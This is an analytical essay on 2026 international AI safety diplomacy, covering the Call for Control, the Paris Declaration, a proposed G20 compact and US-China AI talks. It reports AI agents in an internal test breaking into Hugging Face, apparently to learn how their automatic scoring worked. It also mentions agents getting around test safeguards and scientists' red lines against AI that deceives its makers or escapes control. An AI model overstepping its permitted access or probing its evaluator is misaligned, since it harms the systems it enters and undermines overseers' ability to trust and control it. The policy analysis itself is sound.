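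Twenty-two leaders had joined when the appeal came out, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They represented 20 countries and the Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported 26 by 25 September. The headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence from the first list, but France joined on 23 September. The United States, China, Britain, Italy and Poland did not join. The appeal creates no legal duty for its signatories.

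### Whether incidents move states more than forecasts

The leaders give two reasons for acting. The first is that capable AI systems had recently got around test safeguards, exploited weaknesses and entered real systems without permission. The best-known case was in July, when agents from an internal OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face. Perspektif reports that outside researchers concluded the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked. Nobody had meant to attack the company. In Beck's terms this was a manufactured uncertainty, and a much better example than the surveillance that Snowden exposed.

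The second reason is that leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outrun the ability to manage it. Fortune reported that executives and scientists from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind had asked the American government in July to help build the tools needed to slow AI down, should that become necessary. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, evidently took such warnings seriously. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), an interview from five days before the appeal, he says that his government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products.

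The two reasons are hard to separate because the incident made the warnings more believable, but a comparison with the previous year helps. In September 2025, also at the opening of the UN General Assembly, the physics Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and many others called for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI. They based their argument on what AI might soon be able to do. Semafor wrote that the United States and China were unlikely to respond and likened the many such appeals to "experts screaming into the void". No group of leaders issued its own text taking up the idea that autumn, and the following February governments in New Delhi endorsed a declaration that did not contain the word "risk". A year after the red lines appeal, heads of government were making a similar demand.

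The incidents probably explain why the Call came when it did, although the models had also become much more capable in the meantime, and more of the people raising the alarm now worked for the companies building them. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory explains fairly well who signed. A country without a frontier developer suffers from an AI disaster but gives up little by demanding tests, which makes it a pusher. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, stayed out of the Call. The theory explains Canada less well, because Canada has an AI developer of its own, Cohere, and its prime minister answered Støre's text message within ten minutes. The theory also cannot explain the timing, because most of the signatories had no frontier developer in February either, when many of them were content to sign the New Delhi text.

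Comparing the Paris Declaration with the Bletchley summit suggests that incidents raise what willing governments ask for more than they change which governments are willing, though the sample is small. The United States and China both signed a warning of catastrophe at Bletchley in 2023, when it rested on forecasts alone. Neither signed the Paris Declaration in 2026, even though real break-ins had occurred by then.

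### What the signatories promised in Paris

About fifty leaders, executives and researchers took part in Macron's meeting on 9 November, many of them by video. The Élysée published the result as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands published its copy as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which lists nine governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face.

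Other lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), a first-day version, lists six governments and ten companies, but neither Britain nor Japan. Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026) counts twelve states on the French list of 10 November, including Kenya but not Britain or Japan. The declaration stayed open for new endorsements, which explains some of the confusion, but the British and Japanese signatures are less certain than the others. The wording also changed. In the French and Dutch copies, but not the Canadian one, the signatories name verification among the matters that need immediate results.

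The signatories made three sets of promises. They agreed to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, particularly cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They accepted that everyone who builds or oversees AI is responsible according to their role, and this second set includes promises made by the developers themselves. They also agreed to work on rapid alerts and a shared way of classifying serious incidents.

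| Promise | Who could check it | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework | Anyone, once it exists; there is no deadline | Nothing |
| Public repository of non-sensitive test results | Anyone can see what is there, but only the testers know what they held back | Nothing |
| Developers disclose capabilities, limits and known risks | Outside evaluators, if they have access | Nothing, unless a national or EU law also requires it |
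| Developers support independent evaluation where "appropriate" | Evaluators can report a refusal | Nothing; the developer can answer that access was not appropriate |
| Developers can shut down models they control, including in training and internal use | The company's staff, or evaluators working inside it | Nothing |
| Sharing information on serious incidents | The company, and sometimes the victim | Nothing, unless a law also requires it |
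| Governments give whistleblowers safe channels | Employees, journalists, parliaments | Criticism at home |

The promise about shutdown is new and worth having, but limited. Developers promise to have a way of stopping their models but do not say when they would use it. The companies at Seoul had at least tied stopping to thresholds they set themselves. The Paris promise also covers only operations "within their control". A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, as Mistral AI does with many of its models, cannot shut down the copies. The developers acknowledge that users can strip the safeguards from such models, but they make no specific promise about it.

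Covering training and internal use is a real gain, because that is where the July agents were running and where the Council of Europe's treaty largely does not apply. An evaluator could easily check the promise by asking for a shutdown drill during a training run, but would have to be inside the company to do so. The developers promise to support outside evaluation only in line with "existing practices and arrangements".

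Incident reporting has a similar weakness. By its own account, OpenAI halted its tests on 19 July after a security alert, connected them with the break-in the next day and told the public the day after that. This was fairly quick, and Hugging Face could compare the account with its own records. But if agents caused trouble that no outsider noticed, only the developer's employees could reveal it, so the whistleblower channels matter. Providing them is also the only promise that each government can keep by itself.

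The Paris Declaration is more detailed than the Call for Control but less demanding. It replaces mandatory testing with support for evaluation where a developer finds it appropriate, and the international institution with an agreement to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This is probably because the leaders in September were making demands of others, whereas the companies in Paris were committing themselves. The governments were also more guarded, recognising a need for clear legal responsibility when AI causes large-scale damage across borders but not promising to create it.

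The strictest sentence in the declaration commits signatories to comply with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so it requires nothing where no such standards exist. In the European Union, as Technomedia points out, the makers of the riskiest general-purpose models already have to run standardised tests and report serious incidents. The EU could already fine them for not doing so before the declaration was made. Technomedia also asks who could make a company delay a launch if an independent test revealed a danger, and the declaration gives nobody that power.

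### Who stayed away

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but his government did not sign. Neither did China or any Chinese developer. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI did not sign either, although all three had made commitments at Seoul. Scientists at Google DeepMind and Meta had signed the July statement about slowing down, but this did not commit their employers.

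A week after the Paris meeting, ten governments signed a different text on AI security. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes an American-led effort to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of the technology. Its signatories mainly want to keep AI out of the wrong hands, whereas those in Paris were also worried about AI that no one controls. Britain and Japan signed in San Francisco, as did Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which had all backed the Call for Control. These governments evidently see no contradiction between the two texts, and they may be right, but their reliance on American chips and models limits how hard they are likely to press Washington.

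### A coalition of middle powers

Støre told the Wall Street Journal that the coalition's purpose was for leaders to step forward and take responsibility where they can. Its members are mostly middle powers, countries with some wealth and diplomatic weight that cannot decide the matter alone. They can still do useful work without the two largest producers. Britain and Canada agreed in October to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations between their institutes, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), issued three days after the Paris meeting, covers AI security and international governance. Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main subject when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy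 in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). If these countries settle on common tests and a common scale for incidents, a later American government could adopt both without negotiating them from the start.

Large states have joined such initiatives late before. The United States refused to sign an earlier "Paris Call", on security in cyberspace, when Macron launched it in 2018, but joined in 2021 after a change of president. Russia and China never joined. That text was also voluntary, so joining placed no binding obligations on the United States.

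The treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a more encouraging case. Canada and Norway helped lead the negotiations in 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the United States still made no new anti-personnel mines for decades and hardly used those it had. It gave up little, because mines were a minor weapon for a country with an air force, whereas frontier AI is central to American economic and military plans. Such a norm can also weaken. Finland, which helped launch the Call for Control, left the treaty in January 2026 because it feared a Russian attack.

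Critics of both declarations mostly want something stronger. The French safety group CeSIA, which had helped organise the red lines appeal, complained that the Paris text was too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The campaign group Pause IA called a march in Paris for 14 November to demand an international treaty. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) describes a planned route from the American embassy to the Chinese one, leaving out the French government, which was hosting the talks.

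Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, offers the most practical criticism. He heads the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. He welcomed the week's calls at the UN but asked every country to act at once on its own territory. He wants governments to license AI systems, make companies and their executives liable for serious harm, halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, and shut out of their markets any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Even a country with no AI laboratory can do the last of these. A small country acting alone would mainly deprive its own people of the product, but no American developer could easily give up the combined market of the Call's signatories and the European Union. The ozone treaty's trade rules and the European rulings on data transfers worked in roughly this way.

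The Netherlands has another possible source of leverage, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But those machines contain American parts, and the Dutch government has so far restricted their export to China at the urging of the US government. It would find it very hard to impose the same restriction on the United States.

Neither declaration mentions market access or exports, so the middle powers have more leverage than they have been willing to use. Using it would make AI more expensive or delay their access to it, and would cause a quarrel with the United States. Accepting such sacrifices would be a sign of cooperation they have not yet reached. They have acknowledged the danger jointly and more precisely than anyone since the Seoul summit. They want to build on existing scientific work, and a few of their promises can be checked,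 such as the repository and the whistleblower channels, but none of this is binding. Danger is a better explanation here than for any other AI text since Seoul, because nobody paid the signatories and no cheap remedy had appeared. The states that produce most of the hazard took no part, though two of the companies that produce it did. Those companies can drop their promises without asking any government in the coalition.

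### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring in the missing states through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke in September about brokering a global agreement there, and Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported the same aim after the Paris meeting. On 30 November, Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He argued that all nations should agree that humans must always keep control, and warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction.

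The G20 is a sensible choice in that the United States, China, India and the European Union all belong to it. But it has no staff of its own and normally acts by consensus, so the American government, which rejects global governance of AI, would have to agree to the whole text. It might agree to general principles, since both the United States and China accepted the AI principles that the G20 endorsed in 2019, which included safeguards for human decision-making. A compact that only repeated the need for human control would therefore add little. Disclosure of incidents and independent checks would be new, and disclosure would be easier to accept for a country that wants to keep its models private.

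Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before the dedicated British AI law that a parliamentary committee requested in September. This is understandable, given the fear that developers will move to wherever the rules are lightest. But Britain is unusual among middle powers because Google DeepMind builds some of the world's strongest models in London. Google did not sign in Paris, yet Parliament would not need any other country's consent to require its London laboratory to report incidents and admit evaluators.

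If the Americans refuse, the others could go ahead without them. In Johannesburg in November 2025, most of the remaining G20 members adopted a declaration even though the United States boycotted the summit. Burnham would then have China's participation, which neither Støre nor Macron secured, but not that of the United States, whose companies lead the field.

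## Talks between the United States and China on AI risk

American companies build the strongest AI models, and Chinese companies build their closest rivals. Neither the US nor the Chinese government joined the Call for Control or the Paris Declaration, but the two governments talked about AI more often in 2026 than ever before. These talks are the hardest test of Beck's prediction, because each government treats the other as a main reason to build AI faster.

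### From Geneva to Lima

Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first talks devoted to AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on it, and no second round followed.

Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. China had not said this before, and American officials had publicly pressed it to do so that spring. But the statement required little change from either country. The United States had already made the same commitment in 2022, along with Britain and France, and nobody has shown that China ever planned to automate the decision. The presidents also did not define "control", so a leader with ten minutes to respond to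 an attack that only software has detected would still formally be in control.

### Two lists from one summit

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a new round of AI talks in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This self-interest is compatible with Beck's concept of enforced communication, which does not depend on goodwill. In July the Chinese foreign ministry said it was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

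Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, on 20 September. By Bessent's account in Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026), they agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI incidents. Bessent hoped to begin work on protocols to give both governments a common understanding of the main risks, such as uncontrolled AI agents and AI-enabled cyberattacks by non-state groups.

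Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the dialogue took place within trade consultations. The officials who negotiate tariffs therefore also handle AI. They have their leaders' attention, which the Geneva delegates mostly lacked, but a quarrel over trade or Taiwan could easily end the AI talks. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks because of US weapons sales to Taiwan.

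Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted the next day, in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Within hours, the two governments published separate lists of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list. The seventh of its eight items sets up a channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November.

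The White House used almost the same words but called the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed on that name. The Chinese list calls it AI throughout. Since the two accounts differ even on the name, a claim that only one government makes needs some caution.

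Berkowitz also points out that neither side had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each would tell the other. The Associated Press, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), found no major breakthroughs but quoted analysts who thought the smaller steps worthwhile, including a plan for a separate memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries.

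### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in a speech that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

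AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries Reuters' report of a television interview Bessent gave on 20 November, after the meeting. He described the agreement in three ways: humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

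These promises differ greatly. The first would apply to a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles automatically, a kind of weapon the US Navy has used for decades. The last would apply only to the order that starts an operation, which no government is known to leave to software. Even the strictest version depends on what "involved" means, since an officer who approves a machine's targets every few seconds is involved in a sense. Outsiders could hardly check whether a government kept any of these promises, because a strike looks much the same whether or not a person approved it.

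China has not confirmed the agreement in its own account of the meeting. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention military decisions. Bessent may be right, since governments often leave things out of such summaries. But the Chinese government published the nuclear understanding of 2024, so its silence this time is some evidence against his claim.

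In September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), but the White House passage on AI covers only the dialogue and the channel.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions, 2024 | Published | Published |
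| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Published | Published |
| Joint prevention of misuse, September 2026 | Not in the AI passage | Reported by Wang Yi |
| Sharing of testing practice, November 2026 | Expected by Bessent | Not in the Shenzhen account |
| Humans involved in military decisions, November 2026 | Reported by Bessent | Not in the Shenzhen account |

Little seems to have followed so far. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military agreement would work. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was operating or who would answer it. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

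### Chips, allies and copied models

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits extend to chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that few Chinese orders were arriving because China wanted to build its own. He thought the Chinese were probably many years behind. If they catch up, the United States will lose much of the leverage the controls now give it.

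The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed that month, supports the same conclusion. Chip controls work poorly if buyers can get the same equipment through a third country, so the United States needs partners who will enforce similar rules.

Chinese companies can also gain some of what the chips would have given them through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Next Web reported that on 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Distillation is common and not itself a crime, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it in talks that July as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters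 it was the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one reason among several.

Distillation is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. A company can copy a model's programming skill without copying the safeguards that make it refuse to write code for a cyberattack. The two governments could reasonably discuss this risk in their dialogue, but it would be hard to separate the risk from the accusation of theft.

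### How each side describes the danger

Bessent's examples from September, runaway agents and non-state groups, suit talks between rivals because neither government has to accuse the other of anything. He blamed the July break-in at Hugging Face on OpenAI's management and said that AI laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. In November, however, he also treated China as part of the danger, warning that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and calling the American lead the best defence.

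Trump mostly talks about the danger of losing. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes him as telling reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." He again opposed new limits on AI on the day of the White House talks. Still, The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) calls the summit the first time the two leaders jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at Shenzhen that regulation could hold back innovation.

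Xi has been more consistent. According to the Chinese summary, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), he said at the White House that AI must remain under human control and that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other". The second remark is a polite complaint about chip controls. It is hard to separate Xi's call for safety from his commercial interest, as it was with DuPont.

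In November, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally gave a much starker warning in Qiushi, the Communist Party's journal of theory. It argued that frontier models already show signs of slipping out of human control, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could endanger human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted on the forum LessWrong, said he knew of no stronger language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards that would apply from a system's development to its retirement, ifeng reported.

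The party uses its journal Qiushi to tell officials how it wants them to think, so the essay is more than one scholar's opinion. But it does not bind anyone, and treating AI as a matter for global governance suits China, which has just founded an international organisation in Shanghai. In Beck's usual picture of staging, powerful producers resist the warnings, whereas in China the ruling party has begun to do some of the staging itself.

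### What the scientists agreed

Chinese and Western scientists have gone much further than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in England in 2023 and met in Beijing and Venice in 2024. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, who is China's best-known computer scientist, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu.

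In Beijing the group proposed red lines under which nobody should develop AI that can copy or improve itself, seek power or deceive its makers without human control, or that helps people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice it worked out how governments might enforce these red lines. Gardels reprints the statement in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

Developers would first test whether a model had reached an early-warning level, below which light testing would be enough. Above that level, they would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the chance of harm is low, and states could have independent experts approve the case before further training or release. An international body would make sure each country had minimum measures in place, including model registration. It could eventually set standards for verification, with market access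 as one incentive. The scientists also wanted independent funds for safety and verification research to grow to a third of spending on AI research and development.

Governments agreed only to exchange views, while the scientists' September lists had already named thresholds, inspections and consequences for refusing them. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an essay for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggests that the official dialogue should turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. The Venice statement would be a sensible place to start.

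Gardels compares the meetings to the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957 and, he says, helped to achieve several arms treaties. The precedent is encouraging, but Pugwash had been meeting for six years before governments agreed on a partial ban on nuclear tests, and by then the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them. Scientists probably helped most with verification. In 1986, American and Soviet scientists set up seismometers near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, which showed that foreigners could monitor a test ban on Soviet soil. Comparable work on AI might show whether a developer can use a chip or an audit log to prove what it trained without revealing the model.

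### An advantage as well as a danger

The same abilities that make AI dangerous also give its maker military, commercial and scientific advantages, whereas no country became more powerful by releasing CFCs. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared how much AI matters for competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult.

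A small calculation shows why. Suppose that a disaster would cost each country 100, and that each country that races adds 5 percentage points to its probability. Suppose also that a lead is worth 8 to the country that has it and costs the other 8, while two countries that both race gain no lead. The expected results, with the American one first, are:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
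| United States holds back | 0, 0 | −13, 3 |
| United States races | 3, −13 | −10, −10 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. When both race, each gets −10 instead of the 0 it would get if both held back. Both would gain from an agreement to hold back, but each would also gain by secretly breaking it, so the agreement's reliability depends on how well compliance can be checked.

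If each racer adds 10 percentage points to the risk instead of 5, a country that races alone gets −2, compared with 0 if neither races. If the other country is racing, it gets −20 by racing too and −18 by holding back. Each should therefore hold back even without an agreement. Fear alone can stop a race, but only if governments believe that their own racing adds more to their expected losses than the lead is worth. The numbers are invented and leave out the ordinary benefits of AI, such as new medicines, which would make holding back less attractive. But the example helps explain why public arguments about the size of the danger matter, and why a president who considers the lead decisive and the danger modest would refuse limits.

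The calculation also assumes that the two countries are equals. China is somewhat behind, so Xi may see less to lose from limits than Trump does, though a freeze today would also keep China in second place. Some supporters of chip controls argue that the controls make caution possible, since a laboratory with a secure lead can give up part of it to work on safety. ABC News reports that Dario Amodei announced a slowdown at Anthropic in September while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. The argument for chip controls is coherent, but it gives China every reason to think that American caution depends on holding China back.

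A channel for communicating about AI incidents avoids these difficulties because it does not require either country to give up chips or models in the AI race. It also makes both countries less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

### The hotline and Beck's realpolitik

The obvious precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. On the most dangerous day, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Khrushchev wrote afterwards that his forces could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber. Eight months later, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, but the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s.

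Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin explained this kind of cooperation in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They argued that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, limiting it if it comes, and spending less on preparing for it, and that they can act on that interest while remaining enemies. The American and Chinese talks fit this description closely. Washington tightened its chip controls and discussed AI safety with Xi within four days, and Bessent said the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

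Beck's cosmopolitan realpolitik predicts more: shared sovereignty and a gradual change in what states want. So far there is little sign of either. This might not have surprised Beck, who warned that superpowers would find the doctrine less attractive than Europeans do. He could also cite the hotline as support for his theory, because he counted the nuclear stand-off as an earlier cosmopolitan moment. Both explanations are therefore consistent with the first small step, but they predict different things after it.

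The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a partial test ban within seven weeks of their 1963 hotline agreement. In 1971 they promised to notify each other of nuclear accidents that could lead to war, in 1972 they limited their missiles, and in 1987 they accepted each other's inspectors. This history is the best argument against dismissing the AI channel as trivial.

The conditions for arms control were better for missiles than they are for AI. Satellites could count missile silos from the 1960s onwards, but although they can find data centres, they cannot show what runs inside them. Each side could also reach a point where more warheads added little, while nobody knows of a level at which a more capable AI model stops being useful. Governments owned the missiles, whereas private companies develop many of the leading AI models.

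China's record with hotlines is another reason for caution. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said the Chinese defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

Judged by the five marks of cooperation, the talks produced only a thin joint acknowledgement, in parallel texts that mention "risks" without naming any. They also produced two checkable promises, to hold an exchange in November and to set up the channel. They led to no official scientific assessment, no binding rules and no change in conduct that required a real sacrifice. Ordinary crisis management explains this result better than cosmopolitan realpolitik does, though it could still be an early stage of something larger.

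The danger posed by AI was one of several causes of the talks. The leaders agreed on them in May, two months before agents broke into Hugging Face, so that incident cannot have started them. It probably shaped the emergency line, since Bessent referred to it when he explained the plan. The trade truce and the habit of ending summits with a list of results also helped bring about the talks. It is hard to say whether they would have happened in a year when relations were bad.

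The United States and China, the main producers of AI, both took part, which has been rare in AI diplomacy since Trump returned to office. But the two governments do not run most of the systems they are discussing. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital, Beijing would at first see only an attack from American servers. Washington could use the channel to say it was an accident, but it would say the same about a deliberate attack. To be believed, it would need the company's records quickly, but California's law generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident.
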